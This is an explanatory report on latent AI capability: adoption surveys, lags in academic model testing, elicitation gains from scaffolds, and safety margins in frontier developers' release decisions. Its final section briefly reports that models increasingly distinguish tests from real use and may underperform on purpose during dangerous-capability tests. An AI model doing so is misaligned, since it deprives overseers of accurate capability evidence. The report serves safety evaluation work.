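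Heavy use grew quickly during 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), a paper by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, reports that the number of people using OpenAI's agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, while use elsewhere was lower and less even. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

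OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found a similar shift among business customers. Between April and November, weekly requests to the company's most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The advanced models' share of requests therefore rose about 2.5-fold. Their share tended to grow faster in departments where a new model had improved more on a benchmark of professional tasks, but the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments, which could easily be due to chance.

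### What independent surveys find

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then broadened the question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Because the new wording caused that jump, only the figures since November 2025 show the recent trend. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks these figures for all businesses, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks them down by size of firm.

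Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, looks at which businesses pay for AI, apparently using data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
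| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% in November 2025, 24.6% by early October 2026 |
| Census Bureau, from Willison | The same, for firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% in October 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms that actively use AI, according to executives | 69% |
| FRED Blog | Businesses that paid for an AI product | more than half in September 2026 |

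These figures differ mainly because the surveys cover different firms and define use differently. Most American employers are small businesses, which use AI less than large ones, and Ramp's customers are probably unusually keen on new software. A firm can also pay for AI, or count itself as an active user, even if only a few of its staff use it.

These measures leave out how much each person uses AI. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. In the United States, about 40% of adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, according to slides for a World Bank conference by Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is what one would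 expect if AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours.

Hours of use were a reasonable measure when people mostly chatted with AI, but they are less useful for agents, which can work for hours after a minute of instruction. Someone who uses AI for an hour a week could now be delegating several days of work. Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

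Even so, most firms report little effect from AI. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses that answered a question about AI's effect on their total employment reported no change. Some firms may be early in the J-curve, paying for training that hasn't yet raised output. The executives in the Yotzov survey expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which is modest if, as OpenAI says, most people barely use the technology.

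### Academic tests of older models

Published research also lags behind the best demonstrations, because researchers often test old models. *Frontier Lag*, which David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, measures this lag. They searched a database of academic work for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper and coded a sample themselves to check its work.

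One study compared models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper it examined, the study measured how many points the best model in the paper trailed the best publicly available model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in the papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

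The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than one in five papers stated when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days between testing and publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers give dates much more often than researchers who test programming. Researchers clearly tend to test models behind the frontier, but the headline figure could be about three times too large.

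This gap is between different models, so it doesn't measure unused capability in any one of them. The audit's findings on test conditions are more relevant to elicitation. Among papers with available full text, only 21.2% of those testing a reasoning model stated whether reasoning was switched on, and 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools stated whether it had access to them. Only 1.2% reported every setting that applied.

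Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. This is more misleading when the result is a failure. If GPT-4o diagnosed a disease correctly in 2024, a stronger model can probably do so in 2026. But a reader in 2026 learns little about current systems from GPT-4o's failure without tools or a careful prompt.

Delays add up, too. Suppose researchers test a year-old model, publish six months later, and a hospital committee reads the paper six months after that. The committee is judging AI by a two-year-old model, perhaps with a poor prompt, and might reasonably reject a tool that would work. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many of the published failures would now succeed. They also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers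 with positive ones.

### Mollick and Narayanan on unused ability

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton at the end of 2025 that if AI development stopped that day, there would still be "10 years of disruption as we figure stuff out". In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 can do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed".

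In one of Mollick's examples, he asked GPT-6 Astra to make a trailer for his book, without giving it clear instructions. The model built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, added voices and music, and delivered the film in 45 minutes. Mollick hadn't known that it could operate Blender. The overhang he describes is mostly an adoption gap, but this example shows that even a heavy user can discover an ability by accident.

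Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, describes companies where a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times as productive, with no similar improvement in the company as a whole. These figures come from his conversations with executives, not from measurements. He blames the lack of company-wide improvement largely on products designed for one person working with one AI. For example, Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but when someone casually asked about a poster, it posted a link to an unfinished draft that its owner hadn't wanted anyone to see.

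In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) believes that the economic potential of current AI is "already there" and doesn't depend on future models. But he expects people to take a couple of decades to realise it, as they make AI reliable, connect it to existing systems, give it the unwritten knowledge of each profession and change regulations. He suggests that people who have had little success with AI may know practical limits the industry has missed.

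Unreliability is the best documented of these obstacles. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent, robust, predictable and safe 15 models were on two benchmarks. Accuracy had risen quickly over 24 months, but reliability had improved only slightly. Narayanan puts the reliability gain at five to ten percentage points.

An agent that is 70% accurate may fail only on certain kinds of task, or it may fail unpredictably on any of them. Suppose a firm gives it 1,000 invoices. If it always handles certain recognisable kinds correctly, and these make up 700 of the invoices, the firm can automate those and give the rest to its staff. If it might fail on any invoice, someone has to check all 1,000. Narayanan points out that the agent benchmarks his team examined didn't distinguish between these cases.

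He also argues that AI speeds up only part of many jobs. In software engineering, writing and debugging code was about a third of the work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it. If AI cut coding time to zero and changed nothing else, engineers would be one and a half times as productive. Mollick's small teams could become ten times as productive only if AI also sped up the other work or the teams skipped some of it. They may be doing both, since Mollick describes them "stepping on the toes of legal, marketing, engineering, and sales".

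Some of Narayanan's evidence is already dated. The reliability tests came out in February 2026, before the models that impressed Mollick. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific invention, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof counts against his view of what models can do, but it has less bearing on his view of deployment, because a firm processing invoices needs the right result nearly every time, not just once.

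Mollick and Narayanan agree that current models could change a great deal, but they disagree about whether the unused ability is ready to use. Mollick thinks it is, because an expert who guides a model well can already get weeks of work out of it, though most people haven't taken advantage of this. Narayanan argues that a model that needs constant checking can't yet do the job on its own, and that making it dependable is part of building the capability.

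The distinction between elicitation and adoption depends on what kind of work remains. If an affordable scaffold that checks the agent's answers would make it dependable, that reliability is latent capability. If no affordable method works, the model lacks the ability to do the job unsupervised, however good its best results are. If the agent already works well at one firm but a similar firm hasn't changed its procedures to use it, the second firm has an adoption gap. Surveys can't settle how much of each there is, because any of the three could lead nine in ten executives to report no effect on productivity.

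### How slow use delays discovery

Total unused capability is the elicitation gap plus the adoption gap. Suppose a model could score 90 on some task, the best anyone has shown is 70, and most users get 40. The elicitation gap is 20 and the adoption gap is 30. If someone finds a method that scores 80, the elicitation gap falls to 10, but the adoption gap grows to 40 until other people copy the method. The adoption gap can therefore grow because elicitation has improved.

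Slow adoption can lengthen the elicitation gap because people discover what AI can do by trying difficult tasks. Someone who uses AI only to rewrite emails won't discover that it can operate Blender. Developers also learn from failures in ordinary use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's self-driving cars began honking at one another at night after crowding into the same parking lot. Waymo would have had trouble finding that problem without putting many cars on the road. If few firms use an agent for real work, its developers see fewer such failures and take longer to build a scaffold that prevents them.

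But a small number of skilled users can make up for low average use, because they can try difficult tasks more often and have a better chance of discovering something each time. As an invented example, suppose a million ordinary users each try one difficult task a month, with a one in ten million chance of discovering a particular method. They would take ten months on average to find it. A thousand experts who each make 100 attempts a month, with a one in 100,000 chance each time, would take one month on average.

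Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* describes how a few Claude Code users, including an Australian goatherd, found a way to get finished programs from it without human intervention. Mollick called this a good example of capability overhang. Once such users publish a method, the elicitation gap narrows for everyone, even if most programmers never try it.

Expert programmers can't discover everything that models can do. Finding out whether a model could plan a hospital's operating schedule takes knowledge of the hospital and access to its records, and a few enthusiasts working at home won't have either. Low use probably delays discovery much more in fields like this than in programming, where anyone with a laptop can test an idea. The delay may be getting shorter, since Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use grew fastest outside its original audience of software developers.

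## Estimating how much a given model has yet to show

A developer that wants to allow for later discoveries needs to forecast how much more people will get out of a model after its release. Lifland and colleagues attempted such a forecast, using techniques published up to October 2023. They asked what happens when someone improves a model with enhancements invented in the years after its release, as could happen if the model were leaked or openly published.

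### Combining many techniques into one number

Lifland and colleagues took compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) from Davidson and colleagues' survey, added several techniques, and scaled most of the numbers down to fit a hypothetical "average task". Their rule of thumb used five kinds of benchmark: question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding, and collections of many tests. A technique that helped with two of the five kept two-fifths of its gain. For example, they estimated that WebGPT, which browses the web, had a CEG of 20 on question answering, and so 8 on the average task.

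Multiplying the gains of techniques that do similar jobs would count the same improvement twice, so Lifland and colleagues raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. A power of 1 treats the two techniques as fully independent, and a power of 0 means the second adds nothing. Looking up similar text in a database resembles browsing the web, so they raised its gain of 2 to the power of 0.2, which increased the total for tools from 8 to about 9. They raised Toolformer's gain of 7 to the power of 0.3, which increased the total to 16.

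They combined the five categories of technique in a similar way. They sorted the category totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and made each power 0.6 times the one before:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.1296

| Category | Total by October 2023 | Power | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for fine-tuning | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
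| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.1296 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the last column gives roughly 45,000, or 4.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This result depends as much on the rule for combining gains as on the gains themselves. Simply multiplying the five totals would give about 860 million, while using only the largest category would give 169. Under the formula, the smaller categories also have very little effect. Doubling the total for tools, for example, would raise the result by only 9%.

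Lifland and colleagues calculated the total at successive dates and fitted a straight line, which rose by one order of magnitude a year. They repeated this, replacing the constant 0.6 with other values they thought defensible. The table gives the slope and the October 2023 total for each value.

| Constant | Total by October 2023 | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 |
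| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 |

There was little evidence for choosing between these constants, because researchers rarely publish results for several techniques both separately and together. One exception was on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several articles. A scaffold called ReAct added 9 points to GPT-3.5's score, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49. The gains added up in full, although Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant.

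The table's running total for data also jumps without explanation from 30 to 134 at a technique with a power of 0, which should have left it unchanged. A missing row may account for the jump. Without the jump, the overall total would be about 19,000.

### Why Lifland and colleagues distrust the result

They asked readers not to take the slope of one "too seriously" and called for experiments to replace it. Many of the inputs were quick guesses, and published gains come from the benchmarks where a technique does best. Newer scaffolds also used more inference compute than older ones, so part of the upward trend comes from this extra compute. On the other hand, they had probably missed many techniques, including some whose gains nobody could express as training compute. They expected these errors to roughly cancel out, but had no calculation to support this.

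A more serious problem is that the line doesn't follow a single model. Researchers measured the techniques on different models, and tended to develop techniques that suited the newest and largest ones. Returns on an old model could therefore have been falling without affecting the trend. Lifland and colleagues thought this likely, and noted that OpenAI had reported GPT-4 gaining less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5.

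The total can be far too high for a given model. Multiplying GPT-3's training compute by 45,000 gives about 700 times GPT-4's estimated compute, and nobody has brought GPT-3 anywhere near the level of a model trained with that much. For GPT-2 at competitive programming, Lifland and colleagues themselves put the limit below 10,000.

CEGs can become enormous just because extra training barely helps, so they recommended tracking raw scores over long periods instead. Their appendix contains a short series of this kind for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. The plain model scored 48.1%. With scaffolds, it scored 56.9% using ReAct (introduced in October 2022), 68.1% using Reflexion (March 2023) and 86.9% using LATS (October 2023). In a year, the gain from the best of these scaffolds rose from 9 points to 39, which took GPT-3.5 past plain GPT-4's average of 79%. But LATS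 is expensive to run, and programming problems suit such scaffolds because an agent can test its own code.

### The correction for a model released in 2026

Most of the 45,000-fold gain no longer counts as latent capability in a new model, because developers now apply many of these techniques before release. Extending the line to December 2026 would add another three orders of magnitude, but a model released that month would already include much of that gain. A new model's latent capability comes only from methods that people find or first apply after its release, so its forecast has to start from zero on that date.

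More of the improvement now comes before release than it did in 2023. GPT-5 had a smaller training budget than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with about 138 for GPT-4.5.

### An illustration with diminishing returns

A straight line is a poor description of one fixed model, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. A simple alternative assumes that the pace of discovery is proportional to what remains to be found:

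shown gain = L(1 − e^(−t/τ))

L is the total latent gain on the day of release, in orders of magnitude of training compute, and t is the time since release. τ is the average time it takes for a piece of the gain to be discovered. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any model.

If L is one order of magnitude and τ is one year, people will have shown 39% of the gain after six months, 63% after one year and 86% after two. In training compute, these gains are factors of 2.5, 4.3 and 7.3, out of a possible 10. The curve starts at the pace Lifland and colleagues estimated, one order of magnitude a year, and then slows. Their straight line would reach a factor of 100 after two years.

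| τ | Shown after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Factor still to find after 1 year if L = 1 | Same if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 86% | 98% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 39% | 63% | 86% | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 3 years | 15% | 28% | 49% | 5.2 | 27 |

A developer that sees modest gains in a model's first six months can't tell whether the total gain will be small and found quickly or large and found slowly. A model with an L of 2 and a τ of 2.3 years would show the same gain after six months, a factor of 2.5, as the model with an L of 1 and a τ of one year. After a year the two would still be close, at 5.1 and 4.3, but the first would eventually reach 100 and the second only 10.

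The curve is also smoother than real discovery. One idea, such as step-by-step prompting, can improve many models at once after months with no progress. L can also change, because it depends on what counts as affordable. A method that is too expensive on release day may be cheap two years later.

### Evidence on the size of the gain

Developers sometimes release several versions of a model built on the same base, and these give a rough idea of L. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 133 on the capabilities index in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base, scored 140 a month later, and an updated R1 scored 142 in May 2025, a gain of 9 points over V3 in five months.

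Most updates have brought much smaller gains than R1's. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points between May and November 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 1 point between March and June 2025. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 4 points below the March version, though the margins of error overlap. R1 gained more because DeepSeek applied a major new training method, while the other updates were probably refinements.

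In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for gains from newer fine-tuning methods across thousands of fine-tuned open-weight models. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. On four of six benchmarks, covering general reasoning and knowledge, that share stayed within two percentage points of 98%, so newer methods had hardly raised the best scores on those benchmarks at a given level of compute.

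Hard mathematics was the main exception. The estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the whole period, partly because newer base models of that size had more training. Zhang and colleagues also tested 2,400 models from April 2024 to March 2026, including new fine-tuned versions of old base models. Again, models exceeded the earlier boundary mainly in mathematics. This suggests a small L for knowledge and a larger one for mathematics, at least from fine-tuning. The benchmarks are short tests, so they provide little evidence of what a scaffold could add on longer tasks.

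Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, measured what better scaffolds add to recent open-weight models. They had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a model's scaffold, using the scores and logs of earlier versions, while the model's weights stayed fixed. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, this raised first-attempt accuracy by 25 percentage points. With the rewritten scaffold, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model scored 16 points higher than the 120-billion-parameter version did with the original scaffold.

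The smaller model's lead disappeared when both models had more attempts. From the eleventh attempt onwards, the larger model had solved more problems at least once, and after 64 attempts it led by 60% to 56%. The smaller model had solved 53 problems at least once in its original scaffold. With the new scaffold it solved 49 of these and seven others, so most of the 25 points came from solving the same problems more often.

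Results on harder tasks were mixed. On the hard questions in HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 71% at least once in 128 attempts with the original scaffold, and 71 to 73% with the improved ones. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 78% with the original scaffold, and none of the 40 scaffolds that the coding agent produced in one run let the smaller model match it. On hard tasks in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, better scaffolds raised the figure from 83% to between 89 and 92%, but switching the model from medium to high reasoning effort also gave 92%.

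A better scaffold can still make an impossible task solvable by supplying missing information. One HotpotQA question required a fact about the film producer George Litto. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the relevant page in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold based its second search on the first one's results, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

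How much a model gains also depends on what it can already do. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports nine automatic searches for better scaffolds on a planning benchmark. Scores rose clearly, by 0.06 to 0.14, in four of the five searches where the model's plans already scored at least 0.27 and planning was not yet the main weakness. In three other searches, where plans started at 0.13 to 0.17, nothing improved beyond noise. For one of these weaker models, the new scaffold raised the share of plans it delivered from 61% to 71%, but the plans were too poor to raise its score. So L can be close to zero for a weak model, even when the same search helps a stronger one.

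### Evidence on the pace of discovery

The average delay of about eight months in the retests of old models is too low because it leaves out discoveries still to come, and a short record isn't enough to tell how much too low it is. Suppose someone looks back one year after a release. If τ, the true average delay, is six months, the discoveries made by then took 4.1 months on average. If τ is two years, they took 5.5 months. A fourfold difference in the true average changes the observed average by only six weeks.

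Historical diffusion lags don't solve this problem because they measure adoption. Comin and Hobijn's 45 years run from a technology's invention to its adoption in an average country, but in the formula, a method counts as shown on the day someone demonstrates it, even if nobody copies it for a decade. Setting τ to 45 years would mean that only 2% of the latent gain was shown in the first year. The lags are more useful for forecasting how long ordinary users take to adopt a method after its publication.

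Automation may be shortening τ. The coding agent in Kim and colleagues' experiments did work that engineers used to do by hand and tried dozens of scaffolds in a run. As coding agents improve, people can use new models to search for better ways of running old ones. The pace at which people discovered GPT-3's capabilities may therefore be a poor guide to the pace for a model released now.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

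Reinforcement learning is a good reason to expect a smaller elicitation gap than in 2023. It rewards models for reasoning and using tools effectively, which engineers once had to arrange with prompts. A model trained heavily on one kind of task should already achieve most of what it can on that task at the same inference cost. Consistent with this, METR found that Codex and Claude Code brought no improvement over its own scaffolds, and the UK AI Security Institute found tentative evidence that the advantage of specialised scaffolds has narrowed.

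One can also put a rough upper limit on the gap for tasks that developers haven't trained for. Suppose a model completes 80% of day-long programming tasks but only 30% of day-long office tasks. If office work is at least as hard for the model as programming, better elicitation could add at most about 50 percentage points. The limit depends heavily on that assumption, which needs separate justification for each kind of work.

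*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tests whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold, comparing models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with mid-tier ones. According to *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on scaffolds for small models, switching between the three scaffolds in that study changed a single model's score by up to 28 points. A difference that large shows that the choice of scaffold still matters, but not whether it matters less for stronger models, since the maximum could come from one of the weaker ones.

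The strongest reason for doubt is that a similar argument would have failed in 2024. That March, METR found it hard to make GPT-4 much better as an agent after OpenAI had fine-tuned it competently. Six months later OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and o1-preview scored almost 7 points above GPT-4o on the capabilities index. The gain came from a kind of training that METR hadn't tried. Tests can show that known methods have little left to add, but they can't rule out another discovery of this size.

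Latent capability is harder to estimate for messy work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that led Epoch's capabilities index. Until someone puts serious effort into scaffolds for this kind of work, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall these models already have the capability to close.

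Costly inference is another possible source of unused capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that enhancements have more room to grow with reasoning models, because users can often improve results by paying for more computation. It therefore recommends that developers forecast how quickly enhancements will progress. Many users already find the strongest models too expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2", let alone for its successors.

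Lifland and colleagues' data allow a simple forecast from inference costs. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 47.0% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt, 74.9% at least once in ten attempts, and 92.1% at least once in a hundred. On the curve they fitted to HumanEval scores, going from 47.0% to 92.1% takes about 160 times as much training compute. Someone who can afford ten attempts today could afford a hundred after a tenfold fall in price, and would gain 17 points without any new technique.

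This works only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded, and a model will fail some problems however many attempts it gets. In Kim and colleagues' chemistry test, GPT-OSS-20B failed all 64 attempts at 68 of the 100 problems, even with the improved scaffold.

At ordinary prices, the gap has probably narrowed for programming and mathematics, where developers have trained models hardest and researchers have looked most for unused capability. There is much less evidence about long, messy tasks, or about what a model can do when someone spends thousands of dollars on one result. A single value of L for a model would hide these differences.

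### How quickly newer models overtake old ones

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. That score is about 6 points above the trend line fitted to models released up to June.

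Comparing this pace with L requires knowing how many index points a tenfold increase in training compute adds. Comparing models within a family gives a rough estimate. Meta's LLaMA-65B took about 13 times as much compute to train as LLaMA-7B and scores 14 points higher, or about 12 points per tenfold increase. Meta's later Llama 3.1 family gives about 8 points, if compute grew in proportion to the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in compute therefore corresponds to about 7 to 10 months of recent progress at the frontier. The margins of error are wide, especially for the older models.

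The table applies these rates to the illustration, with τ at one year.

| Time since release | Points gained by the best new models | Points gained by the old model if L = 1 | Same if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 9 |
| 1 year | 14 | 5 to 8 | 10 to 15 |
| 2 years | 28 | 7 to 10 | 14 to 21 |

The old model falls behind from the start if L is 1, but could roughly keep up for a year if L is 2. DeepSeek's base model did keep up for a while, gaining 9 points in five months while the frontier trend rose about 6. According to an informal guess mentioned earlier, inference spending on the scale of human wages might give a model the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, which would be worth 7 to 14 points. But new methods usually work on new models too, so better elicitation of an old model doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the best enhanced system.

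Models now lose the lead quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If τ is one year, people will have shown only 13% of a model's latent gain after seven weeks.

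A model that has lost the lead may be only slightly behind. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances by about 2 points in seven weeks, and an enhancement with a CEG of around 1.5 could make up the difference. A better model elsewhere also doesn't reduce what the old one can do. If a task requires 150 points on the index, a model improved from 145 to 151 can do it, even if the newest model scores 174.

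## What unused capability means for the decision to release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack computer networks or make biological weapons. A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task, because the testers may have lacked the right methods or enough time. The results are therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating them this way even when testers have used the best enhancements available, because people may find better ones later.

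Testers can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. It would fail thirty times in a row only 4% of the time, so thirty straight failures would be fairly good evidence that the success rate is lower than 10%, but only with the prompt and scaffold the testers used.

Some models also behave differently when tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for an elicitation method that overcomes this or, failing that, a cautious estimate from the high end of the model's honest results.

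### How a safety margin works

With a safety margin, a developer takes precautions at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on a test of hacking skill, and testers get a new model to score 52. The testers expect later methods to add 12 points in total, with an average discovery time of one year. The best demonstrated score, following the curve of diminishing returns used earlier for latent gains, would be about 57 after six months, just under 60 after a year and 62 after two. The model would cross the danger level about 13 months after its release, with no change to its weights.

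If the developer sets a margin of 12 points below its threshold of 60, it acts at 48. The model scored 52, so the developer adds safeguards or limits access from the first day. With a margin of 5 points, the developer would act at 55 and would release the model without these precautions. A model that scored 45 would pass under either margin, and even a gain of the full 12 points would leave it at 57, still below the threshold.

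The margin may be too small if the forecast underestimates how much later methods add. If they added 24 points instead of 12, the first model would cross the danger level after about five months, and the model that scored 45 would eventually cross it too.

### Pass marks and what replaced them

Davidson and colleagues suggest building the margin into the test by lowering either the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of tasks a model must pass. They took the idea from Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the danger threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Even at a 10% success rate, someone who can check the results and try 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success.

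The 2023 policy also included a "scaling buffer", a sixfold margin in the scale of training. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict buffers with its techniques. Some tests also left out basic elicitation methods, such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

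A sixfold buffer might not have lasted long if it also had to cover discoveries made after release. If the total latent gain were equivalent to training with ten times the compute, and the average discovery time were one year, people would use up the buffer in about 18 months. If the gain were a hundredfold, they would use it up in about six months.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, relies on written arguments instead of fixed levels. For each dangerous ability, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its regular risk reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A written argument can take in more evidence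 than a pass mark, including evidence about later enhancements. But it would be much harder for outsiders to notice that a company's arguments had become less cautious than to see that it had changed a pass mark from 10% to 20%.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capability because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. OpenAI therefore includes "appropriate safety margins" in its decisions. The framework doesn't specify how large these margins are, but it gives an example: OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

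Other decisions have followed much the same rule. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI said this evidence, though preliminary, had made its work on monitoring and containment during training more urgent.

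Acting whenever danger can't be ruled out is a sensible precaution that doesn't require a numerical forecast. It works only if the testers try hard, because a careless test makes a capable model look safe. The rule also needs a time limit, because testers might be able to rule out that a model is dangerous with today's methods but not with next year's.

### Whose effort the tests should match

Goemans and colleagues consider a model's absolute ceiling an increasingly "elusive target" for testers, so they would ask instead what a given actor could elicit in a given time. To test this, a developer would first decide which people it is worried about, then give a test team similar skills, money and access. Two days of work on prompts won't reveal much about what a criminal group could do with $100,000 and six months, while a team of experts with a large budget might greatly overstate the danger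 from a lone novice.

Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe who might misuse a model and what resources they would have. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, and the other concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Neither threshold specifies how long those people may spend looking for better ways to use the model.

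The time period is the hardest part of the standard to test, because a test team can't use methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer that wants to cover the next twelve months has to test with current methods and add a margin for later ones. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for gains from inference compute, which follow clearer trends than gains from scaffolds. They concede that basing safety decisions on such forecasts is still difficult, and that developers may not be able to anticipate everything other people will elicit.

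In December 2025, few companies had committed to anything this specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company justified why its elicitation methods were comprehensive enough to match those of likely attackers. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they recognised the need to match realistic attackers but gave no figures for how much effort this would take. Five companies scored zero.

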